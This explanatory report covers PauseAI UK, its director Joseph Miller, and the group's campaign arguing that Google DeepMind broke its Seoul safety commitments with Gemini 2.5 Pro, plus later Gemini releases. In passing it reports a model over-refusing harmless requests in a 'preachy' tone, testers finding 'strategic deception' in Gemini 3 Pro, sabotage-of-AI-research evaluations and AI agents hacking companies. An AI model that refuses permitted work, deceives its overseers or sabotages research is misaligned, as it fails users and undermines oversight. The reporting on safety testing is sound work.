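# Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK and the campaign against Google DeepMind

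## What is PauseAI UK, and who is Joseph Miller?

PauseAI UK is a British campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, everywhere at once, until developers can show that it is safe. It belongs to PauseAI, an international movement that Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, is the director of PauseAI UK. In 2025 the group accused Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory headquartered in King's Cross, London, of breaking a public safety promise when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model.

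Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of general capability when it was released. Companies usually describe such a model, and report their safety tests on it, in a document called a model card. The British government also tests frontier models itself, through the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until early 2025. AISI grew out of the summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the first international meeting of governments on the dangers of advanced AI. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other companies signed voluntary commitments on frontier safety, and the dispute is over whether Google kept them.

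### The demand

*One Year of PauseAI UK* (Miller, 2026), a review of the chapter's work that also appeals for money, gives the fullest account of what the group wants. Governments would agree to a global pause and set up an international AI Safety Agency to supervise it and decide when developers could safely build more powerful AI. Any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system. In Miller's view, countries that expect others to shut them out of the benefits could use the veto to hold out for a fair share, and democracies that fear an authoritarian state will turn the system on its own people could use it to hold out for a deployment that helps citizens everywhere.

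Miller argues that such an agreement could hold because governments could control access to the hardware. Training a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, so governments that policed the supply chain could see who was buying them and block sales. Miller defers to other organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, on how to draft a treaty and enforce it.

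The chip argument works better against large companies than small ones. A reader of an earlier essay by Miller objected that much of the danger comes from hobbyists and independent researchers, who may find far more efficient ways to build AI on computers that no government can police. If so, a pause enforced through chips would work only for a limited time. The plan also requires a great deal of trust in the agency. Once researchers have solved alignment (the problem of getting AI to do reliably what people intend), Miller would have the agency control any superhuman AI before its deployment and use it to enforce the agreement. This would give enormous power to a body that does not yet exist, and the main check Miller describes is the veto.

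Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, raised a more familiar objection in 2026, that a pause would let other nations exploit the technology at Britain's expense. Miller replied in PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* that no serious advocate wants Britain to stop alone. He wrote that the pause would come by international agreement and cover only the most powerful systems, not narrow tools such as those for medical diagnosis. This is a fair answer to Kendall, but it makes the pause depend on Washington and Beijing, where a British campaign has little influence. Miller's request to the British government is correspondingly modest. He wants it to lead the negotiations, as host of the Bletchley summit.

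### Miller's reasons

Miller worked in AI before he became a campaigner. He studied mathematics, worked as a software engineer and in 2021 built one of the first text-to-image websites, which gained over a million users in less than six months. PauseAI UK says on its fundraising page that he has more than four years' experience in technical AI safety and is working on a PhD at Oxford. It is unclear when he started the PhD. The introduction to one of his essays gives the date as autumn 2026, but OxTalks, the university's events listing, already gave his affiliation as Oxford in November 2025, when it advertised his talk "Why AI Will Cause Human Extinction" in the bar of Reuben College.

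*The story of AI might be this* (Miller, 2026) opens with a 14-year-old boy who killed himself in 2024 after ten months of conversation with a chatbot. Miller writes that nobody at the company wanted this to happen. Engineers train a very large network on a great deal of data and find out afterwards what it does, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity have given companies reason to make their chatbots safe, but chatbots still do serious harm. Miller concludes that negligence cannot fully explain this, that making AI do what people want is an unsolved scientific problem, and that a far more capable system would have the same flaws with far worse consequences.

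The first half of this is persuasive. The step from a harmful chatbot to the end of humanity needs more support, since imperfect control over a weak system is not enough to establish how likely a strong one is to escape control altogether. For this step Miller relies mostly on authority, citing Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three pioneers of modern AI who have warned of extinction, and a 2023 survey of more than 2,000 AI researchers in which the median answer put the chance of extinction at 5%.

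Miller is not hostile to technology in general. The essay praises AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. In 2024 he wrote that, given the benefits, he would accept roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction from each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models, and guessed that GPT-5 would carry about that much risk. By September 2026 he sounded much more worried. A warning of a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade was then widely reported, and Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, quotes Miller's response outside Downing Street: "If we don't pause, 10 per cent is somewhat optimistic." The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is for a single model and the second covers several years of models. Although the title of his Oxford talk was starker, Miller also told Foot that he did not expect extinction, because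 he thought people would see the danger and stop.

### From two people to a chapter

Alistair Stewart organised the first PauseAI protest in Britain, outside Google DeepMind's London office in May 2023. Only Miller joined him. The two set up a table and a banner and handed out academic papers and chocolate brownies, according to Valentine Jones in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI*. PauseAI dates the protest to 19–22 May and lists four more in London by mid-July, then one at Bletchley Park on the first day of the summit. In October 2023, *The International PauseAI Protest*, by Miller, Elmore and joepio (Meindertsma's username), advertised demonstrations in seven countries on a single day. The three also set out the questions on which they thought the case for a pause depended, such as how hard alignment is and how much risk is acceptable.

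Miller did not run the chapter from the start. Some time after the Bletchley summit, the host of The Human Podcast introduced William Baird as PauseAI's UK director in *Why I Dropped Everything To Try Pause AI Development*. Baird had left a farm in New Zealand to campaign in Britain.

PauseAI UK grew slowly. On Sunday 9 February 2025, just before a summit on AI in Paris, about 20 people met in Parliament Square to call for a treaty to pause AI. Miller, who co-hosted the protest, told Valentine Jones that governments were "racing ahead with no consent from society". He later called the low turnout an anomaly, saying he had been busy and had put little work into the protest. Still, when he began to spend most of his time on PauseAI UK, around the middle of 2025, all of its protests had drawn fewer than 50 people. No prominent politician or scientist was associated with PauseAI, and he was running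 the chapter largely by himself. A bigger protest at Google DeepMind and the open letter from parliamentarians followed that summer.

### Organising the already worried

In his 2026 review, Miller bases PauseAI UK's strategy on a simple model of public opinion. In Miller's model, the amount of evidence people need before they start to worry about superhuman AI follows a bell curve. As AI improves, more people become worried, whether or not a campaigner has talked to them. PauseAI UK therefore leaves mass persuasion to other organisations, which already put significant resources into it. Its own job is to find people who have just become worried and give them something to do, such as joining a march, meeting their MP or starting a local group.

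The events of September 2026 fit this model quite well. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days. But two weeks of alarming stories about AI agents hacking companies seem to have moved them more than any steady rise in capability did. The model also doesn't account for people who get used to a technology as it spreads.

Miller wants the group to look and sound moderate. Many members have never campaigned before, which he considers a strength because it makes the group more attractive to people who take little interest in politics. The group keeps a measured tone, is absolutely committed to non-violence, and stays non-partisan by sticking to one issue. Its main demand is in its name, which Miller calls a safeguard. He says campaigners are always under pressure to weaken their demands, and that it would be embarrassing for an organisation with "pause" in its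 name to do so.

Despite its name, PauseAI UK also backs measures well short of a global pause. Miller supports stronger legal liability for AI developers, for instance, partly because it would make AI safer and partly because such campaigns earn the group influence and credibility. He gives the example of the open letter to Google DeepMind, which pressed the company to honour promises it had already made and which he thinks helped give PauseAI UK a voice in British AI policy.

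Miller sketches two ways the campaign might lead to a pause. In the first, PauseAI UK becomes a special interest group with 10,000 dedicated volunteers. His model is the American sugar lobby, which once tied up a politician's phone for five weeks after a passing remark about the industry. Every MP would have 20 volunteers in the constituency ready to write and come to meetings. (Across 650 constituencies that makes 13,000 people, which is more than the target.) After a serious AI accident, the volunteers would contact every major newspaper and protest wherever the prime minister went until negotiations began. The thinking is that MPs lack pressure more than information. Miller was already saying in July 2025 that politicians "can't plead ignorance any more", as Loubser reported in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*.

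The second scenario is a mass movement. Protests keep doubling in size every seven months. Then a significant but survivable AI catastrophe frightens millions of people, a million of them march through Westminster, and the prime minister commits to opening talks on a pause. The scenario depends mainly on the catastrophe to produce a march that large. The chapter's largest march up to the time of the review drew about 300 people, and at one doubling every seven months it would take nearly seven years to reach a million.

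One reader of the review estimated the chance of the second scenario at 0.5%, by multiplying a 50% chance that the growth trend lasts, a 10% chance of a large enough warning event, and a 10% chance that a government responds to the protests. Miller answered, correctly, that the last two are far from independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of the disaster nearer 30%. For the first scenario, he gave the chapter about a 20% chance of reaching 10,000 dedicated volunteers before AI transforms the world, or 50% with ten staff, but he reached those odds by redefining a dedicated volunteer as someone who gives five hours a month. In June 2026 the chapter had about 20 people who did more than three hours a month behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who turned out fairly reliably when asked.

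Other critics worry about what happens if the plan succeeds. One reader of Miller's 2024 essay argued that thoughtful insiders handle complicated technical questions better than mass movements do, citing environmentalism, which had good science behind it but then spent years fighting nuclear power. Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He replied that the present course is riskier still, that abolitionists and suffragettes are as fair a comparison as environmentalists, and that a simple demand like a pause is harder to distort than a goal like environmental justice. He conceded that supporters might be starting something they could not later control.

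A commenter raised a related worry under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a 2026 post by Matilda da Rui, Miller's deputy, and Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global. The commenter argued that when a movement gathers political will without the skill to direct it, more competent political actors soon take it over. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was meant to protect Americans from the railroad companies but may have ended up helping those companies suppress competition. Da Rui and Fournes have a defence against drift inside the movement, since PauseAI Global can withdraw the name from a chapter that abandons the mission. But neither that nor Miller's point about the name would stop a government or a company from using public alarm about AI for its own purposes.

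### Structure and money

PauseAI is a federation. PauseAI Global, registered as a foundation in the Netherlands since February 2024, provides seed money to start national chapters and coordinates campaigns between them. PauseAI US, unlike the other chapters, runs independently. By its leaders' count, PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in its first three years. In 2025 it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on risks from AI, and advertised four paid jobs because of it.

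PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year. Global paid all of it until 2026, when the chapters started becoming separate legal entities that raise their own funds. Miller wrote on 5 June 2026 that Global could cover the British chapter only to the end of that month and that he had no funding arranged after that. Six days later he had raised about £5,000. On its fundraising page, which is undated but apparently from later that summer, PauseAI UK reported around £13,000 from individual donors in two months and enough money left for roughly three months of minimal spending. At that rate, donations would cover a little over three quarters of its usual annual costs.

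Much of the money offered to the group came on condition that the donor's name be kept from the public, and Miller has published rules for accepting it. The group must know who every large donor is. Anyone who gives more than £10,000 has to explain where the money came from and declare any major financial interest in AI. The board, which includes Miller and Meindertsma, checks gifts before the group accepts them. Miller said he would have preferred fully public accounts. The rules should make it harder for, for example, an investor in one AI company to fund a campaign against another, but outsiders have to trust the board to apply them.

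The chapter was still running in mid-September, when it held the protest at Downing Street. About 830 people donating £10 a month would pay for everything it does. That is a small fraction of the number who signed up in September, though signing up is free.

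## Did Google break its Seoul commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro?

PauseAI UK accused Google of breaking two of the eight commitments it signed in Seoul. The accusation is mostly right about one, a promise to explain what part outsiders play in safety testing. The evidence that Google broke the other, a promise to assess risks before deployment, is weak, and the campaigners at first claimed more than the text supports. Google denies breaking any of the commitments.

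### What Google signed

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the Seoul summit, with sixteen companies signed up. The UK government's press release from that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), gives the summit dates as 21 and 22 May. TIME wrongly dates the summit to February 2024, as does Nolan's Fortune article, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025).

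Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rulebook requires AI developers to share their models for evaluation. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, so a company can break them without breaking the law.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the government's text. In commitment I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their frontier models "across the AI lifecycle", including "before deploying that model or system". The language on outside testers is weaker. Companies "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for example from independent evaluators, their home governments, or other bodies those governments approve.

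It is unclear whether AISI counts in that list as part of Google's home government. The commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) took that country to be the United States for Google. If so, AISI is only one of several outside bodies that Google might consult. But the press release lists the signatory as "Google / Google DeepMind", and DeepMind's headquarters are in London, so a British minister could reasonably take the home government to be Britain's.

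In commitment VII, the companies promise to "provide public transparency on the implementation of" the first six. They may withhold anything that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Even then, they should share more detail with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, as appropriate.

In Commitment VIII, companies promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments, academics and the public help assess the risks of their models. The words "if at all" mean a company with no outside testers could comply by saying so.

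The document also lists good practices near the top, including to "publicly report model or system capabilities", limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. TIME and Nolan both quoted "publicly report" but extended it to risk assessments, which fall under commitment VII and its exceptions. None of these passages sets a deadline, and the document does not define "deploy".

### From release to disclosure

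Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but published no safety report with it. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the report was delayed because the release was "experimental". Doshi said that Google releases such models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a model card when the production version launches.

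Nolan and Kahn had also asked Google, which had given AISI earlier versions of Gemini, whether AISI or its American counterpart had evaluated this model. They reported on 9 April that the company's statement did not address the question.

Google published the first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. The safety results in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) come mainly from five automated tests, each scored as a change from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. For instance, Google reported that the rate at which text answers broke its content policies had fallen by 3.6 percentage points, but it did not give the rate itself. It said the model's main safety limitation was a tendency to refuse harmless requests, sometimes in a "preachy" tone. Google also said it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but it gave no results for those tests and mentioned no outside testers. Fortune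 reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager".

On 28 April Google replaced this with a 17-page version that had fuller results and referred to "third party external testers" without naming them. The 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers the same topics. Google tests for four kinds of severe risk: cyberattacks, automation of AI research, deception by the model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, it defines critical capability levels, at which a model without extra safeguards could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning.

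Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it did reach the alert threshold for one of them, which concerns help with cyberattacks. On one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy problems, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google said it would test more often and speed up its safeguards. For more than a month after the release, people outside the company had no way of knowing that the model had reached the threshold. It is unclear whether Google knew on 25 March.

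A longer technical report followed in late June. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background document for the open letter, complains that none of the reports by then had named the outside testers or disclosed whether governments were among them. Google answered only in August, when TIME asked. It said it had shared the model with AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. However, AISI had received it only after 25 March.

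### Was an "experimental" release a deployment?

Doshi's explanation works only if an experimental release does not count as a deployment. That could be true if a company lent an unfinished model to a small group of testers and completed its safety work before anyone else got access. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had rolled out Gemini 2.5 Pro to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. The company wrote on X that it wanted to get "our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap".

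The model also stayed the same when Google changed its label from "Experimental" to "Preview". Google's April model card for the "Preview" reports benchmark scores for the March model, and a footnote in the May version explains that the earlier "Preview" was the model Google now called "Experimental (03-25)". Google's first safety report for the supposedly more finished product therefore described a model that the public had already been using for three weeks.

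PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, argues that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". This is right, because models are assessed before deployment in case strangers misuse them or are harmed by them, and both can happen just as easily when a model has "experimental" in its name.

Whether AISI tested the model in time also depends on how deployment is defined. Google told reporters in August that its models undergo checks by AISI and others "as part of our development process". That fairly describes testing in April or May if deployment means the launch of the finished version, but if the model was deployed on 25 March, AISI was testing a product already on the market.

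### The charge, clause by clause

PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* makes two accusations. The first is that Google violated the spirit of commitment I, because its first safety report came almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. This accusation doesn't fit commitment I well, because the commitment is about assessing risks, and a company could do that thoroughly without telling anyone. PauseAI also left out the words "internal and" when it quoted the clause, which refers to "internal and external evaluations". The omission makes the clause look much more like a duty to use outside evaluators.

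The first version of PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest*, the web page for its June demonstration, wrongly stated that Google had pledged to test its models "with independent third-party evaluators before release". PauseAI later corrected the page to say that Google had promised to consider outsiders' results "as appropriate". It also changed its request from proper external testing before release to timely reports on Google's own pre-deployment tests. The corrected page still gave 2025 as the year Google signed up to a G7 code of conduct on AI, although it did so in October 2023.

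Google said in April, both to Fortune and in the first model card, that it had assessed the risks before 25 March, and there is no evidence that it skipped testing altogether. It is less certain that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities by then. In the May card Google wrote that its evaluations of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. Google sets its alert thresholds low so that, if a model stays below one, it can assume that no model built before the next round of testing will reach the critical level. By this reasoning, it tests at regular intervals and after unusual jumps in capability, and does not need a full round of tests before each release.

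That is a defensible system if capabilities grow smoothly. The prediction was right in this case, as Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed below the critical levels. But Google could only discover that the new model had crossed an alert threshold by testing it, and the company did not say when it ran those tests. The April card says that evaluations "were held prior to release". A nearly identical sentence in the May card lacks those words. This may just be tidying, since by then the card covered two versions of the model. Still, it is unclear how much Google knew about the model's dangerous capabilities at the time of release.

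None of this proves that Google broke the letter of commitment I. AISI's late access doesn't prove it either, because the commitment says only that companies "should" consider outside results "as appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion. But the late access does seem to break the spirit of the commitment, because an outside evaluator is useful before deployment if it can find a reason to wait, and AISI had no chance to do that.

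The late access is harder to reconcile with an older promise than with the Seoul commitments. At Bletchley in 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that governments and companies would work together to test new models before release. Four major developers agreed to this, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to give AISI pre-release access. Nobody seems to have published the terms, so it is impossible to check whether Google broke them. The Seoul commitments are weaker on this point, but their text is public.

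The late report fits better under commitment VII, the promise of public transparency. This commitment also sets no deadline, so Google did not break its letter. Google arguably broke its spirit, because it published no safety results at all for 22 days and none on dangerous capabilities for 34. The text allows exceptions where publishing would increase risk or expose commercial secrets, but in its statements to the press Google cited neither and relied on the "experimental" label.

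Google did not meaningfully break its narrower promise to report capabilities and limitations. It published benchmark scores, and the April model card briefly covers the model's limitations and intended uses.

PauseAI's second accusation, that Google "explicitly violated" commitment VIII, is much stronger. Google published nothing about outsiders' involvement until 28 April. Its phrase "third party external testers" didn't explain how the testers were involved or whether any worked for a government. In the May card's section on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, Google reported only its internal results, while noting that it left some of the work on chemical risks to the outside testers. The public learned of AISI's role from a magazine five months after the release.

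On any ordinary reading, Google was in breach of the letter of Commitment VIII until August. It had promised to explain whether governments help to test its models, which is hard to reconcile with ignoring Fortune's direct question about it. Google could reply that the commitment doesn't require a separate explanation for each model or oblige companies to respond to journalists. A general account of how it works with outside testers might have been enough, but Google didn't point to one when Fortune asked.

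A Google spokesperson told Fortune in April that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". In August Google said it was fulfilling its commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone "rigorous safety checks" like its other models. Neither statement addressed the wording of commitment VIII.

### Was there a deadline to miss?

Some people who worry about AI risk disliked the accusation too. One online critic pointed out that Google had promised to report its models' capabilities, but not to do so by the day of public release. Google and other companies had also promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, again without a deadline. That earlier pledge is more specific about what the reports should contain, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the results of adversarial testing.

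Another commenter answered that people expect a company that promises to inform the public to do so in time for the information to be useful, and that the natural time is when the model comes out. If Google had meant something else, it could have promised a report within two months, or tests every four months instead of for each model. Google did announce something like this in its first model card, three weeks after the model came out, saying it would publish a technical report for each family of models and separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach over time, but they are supposed to explain the change publicly.

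The critic also thought that public release was the wrong moment to focus on, since most of the risk comes from what companies do with powerful models internally. That may be true of the risk that an AI escapes its developers' control, but it is less true of the risk that a model helps strangers hack computers. Commitment I also covers the earlier stage, since it refers to risk assessment "before and during training", and *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) discusses what companies should disclose then. A related objection was that a same-day deadline would make companies rush their evaluations, and that a month's grace would be better. Google's first model card would have met a one-month deadline, but the company's results on dangerous capabilities would have missed it by a few days.

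A defender of the letter replied that the delay mattered mainly because it suggested Google had not tested the model thoroughly before release and had used no outside testers. Google's admission about AISI supports part of this. The rest is a guess, because Google did not tell TIME when Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis got the model, and private testers might have had it before the government did. Even so, the critic apologised for not having read everything first and agreed that on balance Google had not fully complied, but added that these particular commitments were perhaps not worth caring much about.

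### Why Google?

The critic's remaining objection was that Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were far worse, and that Google was at worst the third-best company at publishing its test results. This objection has considerable merit. TIME reported at the end of August 2025 that xAI had not released a safety report for Grok 4, which came out in July. xAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, and publishing no report is worse than publishing one late. Nolan found Meta's model card for Llama 4 about as thin as Google's first one.

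OpenAI is a closer comparison. In February 2025 it launched Deep Research, a tool for long online research tasks, without a safety report. It said it had tested the tool rigorously beforehand, and it published the report 22 days later, the same time Google took to produce its first model card. OpenAI declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Google could not have used that excuse for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it was advertising as the best model in the world.

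Miller told TIME that PauseAI UK was also concerned about other companies' apparent violations, and had picked Google because it was nearby. Google DeepMind was the only frontier AI company headquartered in Britain, which made it a sensible target for a group that lobbies MPs. The letter's defender added that Meta and xAI already had a poor reputation for safety, whereas Google DeepMind had a fairly good one and most people didn't know it had fallen short.

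## How did the campaign press Google, and did Google change?

PauseAI UK pressed Google with a protest outside its offices in June 2025 and a letter from parliamentarians two months later. Google has since improved some of its practices. It published safety results for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the day of release, and outsiders tested the model beforehand. But it does not seem to have met any of the letter's three demands in full, and there is little evidence that the letter caused the improvements.

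### A mock trial in King's Cross

On Monday 30 June 2025 protesters marched through King's Cross and put Google on mock trial outside the Google DeepMind offices in Handyside Street, for breaking the promises it made in Seoul. Loubser reported that Ella Hughes organised the protest. Miller hosted the sign-up page. Hughes said the company needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention", even if politicians were letting things slide.

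The protest's slogan compared AI companies with sandwich shops, which have more rules to follow. Louis Bergman, who lobbies Congress on AI and had flown in from Philadelphia, made the same point about meat packers and hairdressers. PauseAI said its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI, but that for now it wanted only "basic accountability". Bergman went further, telling Loubser that AI would kill "you and your kids", and Tom Bibby, who ran PauseAI's communications, called human extinction "an incredibly likely scenario" if nobody acted.

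A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Loubser that the company was committed to developing AI safely and continued to "evolve our model testing and reporting". The statement did not mention the Seoul commitments.

Estimates of the crowd's size vary. Three days before the protest, Foot reported in *Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI* that PauseAI expected more than 100 people, and the sign-up page already listed 100 as going. One press report counted just over 60, and MIT Technology Review later put the crowd at a few dozen. The two press figures are roughly compatible, and both suggest that many who signed up stayed away. PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet, which is plausible because all of the British chapter's earlier protests had drawn fewer than 50 people.

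Many of the protesters probably came from PauseCon London, PauseAI's first training conference, which ended with the protest. The British chapter ran it on behalf of PauseAI Global. PauseAI UK's event page, *PauseCon London 2025*, advertised training in community building, social media and digital organising, and a talk by Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture. The page lists 96 people as having gone, but Miller later put the number at about 60 volunteers from around the world. If most of those 60 joined the protest, they made up the bulk of the crowd, and the turnout is weak evidence of support for the campaign in London.

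The conference may have mattered more than the protest. Miller credits it with reviving PauseAI Germany, which later got 150 professors in Germany to sign a petition.

### The letter to Demis Hassabis

PauseAI UK published its open letter to Hassabis on 29 August 2025. Volunteers had gathered the signatures by emailing their MPs, and the group gave the story to TIME before publication.

The letter made three demands:

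1. Google DeepMind should define "deployment" in line with common understanding, so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. It should publish a specific timeline for releasing safety reports on all future models.
3. For each release, it should say which government agencies and independent groups are involved in testing, and exactly when they test.

PauseAI's page for the June protest lists the same three demands word for word, so the politicians were signing the campaigners' text. The letter mentions the risk of extinction, but it was easy to sign because it requests only an explanation of how Google is keeping a promise, not a pause or a new law. It relies mainly on commitment VIII, about disclosing the role of outsiders, which is the strongest part of the case against Google.

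Several signatories added statements. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on digital rights, wrote that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and that people needed to know who had tested a model and when. Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, told TIME to imagine a carmaker releasing a vehicle and asking the public for feedback when the brakes failed.

The signatories had reason to doubt that the government would act. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to align with the Trump administration. Miller told TIME that voluntary commitments were "just not working" and that it was time for real regulation.

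### Sixty lawmakers, fourteen MPs

TIME wrote of 60 UK parliamentarians and Nolan of 60 UK lawmakers. The letter's own page lists 63, spread across five chambers.

| Chamber | Signatories | Members (approx.) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| House of Commons | 14 | 650 | 2% |
| House of Lords | 22 | 830 | 3% |
| Scottish Parliament | 10 | 129 | 8% |
| Senedd (Wales) | 7 | 60 | 12% |
| Northern Ireland Assembly | 10 | 90 | 11% |

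All 63 signatories are lawmakers, but only 14 are MPs. Another 20 are peers, and two are bishops who sit in the House of Lords. The other 27 belong to devolved legislatures, which have little say over how Britain regulates AI companies.

Only three of the 14 MPs came from Labour, which had about 400 MPs and was the only party in a position to legislate. Eight were Green or Plaid Cymru MPs, who made up both parties' entire membership in the Commons at the time, with four each. Two were Conservatives and one was an independent. The letter had cross-party support, including from well-known figures such as Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, but it was not a sign that the governing party was turning against Google.

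Still, this was a good result for such a small group, and it gave the chapter a list of sympathetic politicians it could contact again.

### Google's answer

Hassabis does not seem to have replied publicly to the signatories. Google responded only through the press, saying in general terms that it was keeping its commitments and stood by its testing and reporting processes. It did not take up any of the three demands.

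The campaign's clearest achievement with Google was that its publicity got the company to name three outside testers and admit AISI's late access. These disclosures partly met the third demand, but they covered only one model, came five months late and gave no dates.

### Did safety reports start arriving on time?

Google did much better at the next big test, the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The company's *Model cards* page dates the model's card to 18 November 2025, the day the model came out. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that the safety results came out with the model, whereas those for Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken about a month.

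Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is also far more informative than the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google explains in 25 pages how it tested for each kind of severe risk and what it found. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulate complete attacks. Google therefore concluded that the model was past the alert threshold but below the critical level. Google even reported some unflattering results, such as outside testers' finding that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances.

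The improvement was less consistent in 2026. Early in the year, Google released an upgrade to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for hard reasoning problems, without safety results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, reports Google's explanation that it did not think the upgrade's extra capability triggered the requirements of its safety framework, but that it had run additional tests and would share them shortly.

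Google can say this because of how it writes its rules. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, it promises a full risk assessment for the "first external deployment" of a new frontier model. Later versions get another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, and Google decides whether they do. In April 2025, Kevin Bankston, the policy expert who had called Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro meager, had already worried that a promise of one full report "per model family" might leave modified versions without safety results of their own, Fortune reported. To publish the timeline the letter demanded, Google would have had to specify which releases get a report.

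The Gemini 4 models are harder to judge because Google released some of them in stages. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon but withheld it from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The first users were vetted cybersecurity defenders, who got the model without its usual guardrails through a scheme called the Fairwind Program, as Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported. Google's explanation of its safety work, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, followed on 13 October, which is also the date on Argon's model card. (Google's list gives only the latest update to each card, so an earlier version may have existed.)

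A gap of two weeks matters less when only vetted users have the model, and a careful company should hold a dangerous model back from the public. But this kind of release shows a weakness in the letter's first demand. PauseAI UK asked Google to treat a model as deployed once it is "publicly accessible". By that definition, Argon was not deployed on 30 September, even though people outside Google were using a version with fewer safeguards than the public would ever get. Google's phrase "first external deployment" seems to cover this case better, although the Gemini 3 Pro report does not define it. It is unclear whether Google accepts the letter's definition.

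Two more Gemini 4 models followed quickly. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reported that Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it topped the company's rankings on 28 October, and that Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. On 23 November Google's list of model cards included neither, though the list may have been out of date or Google may have published the cards elsewhere. If Google had not published a card for Neon, people had been using the model for at least five days without a safety report, which is what the campaigners had complained about with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

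### Did outsiders test the models first?

Google reports that independent groups tested "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, using methods they chose themselves, and that their findings informed the company's judgement about whether the model had reached a critical level. Google therefore received outside results while it could still have delayed the launch, which was the main thing missing when AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro late.

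The testing seems to have been substantial. One evaluation used about 75,000 prompts to see whether the model would help with extremism or with undermining democracy. Another tested whether it could sabotage AI research. Testers also found that the model could save trained people some time on chemical and biological tasks, but was of little use to novices and sometimes made them do worse.

Miller writes that AISI had access to Gemini 3 Pro before deployment, but Google does not mention AISI in the report. Google refers throughout to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers cannot tell how many there were, and it gives no dates. The one outside group it credits with a safety study, Panoplia Laboratories, ran a laboratory trial using older models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz was disappointed by how little Google disclosed about external testing and could not understand why it left out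 the names.

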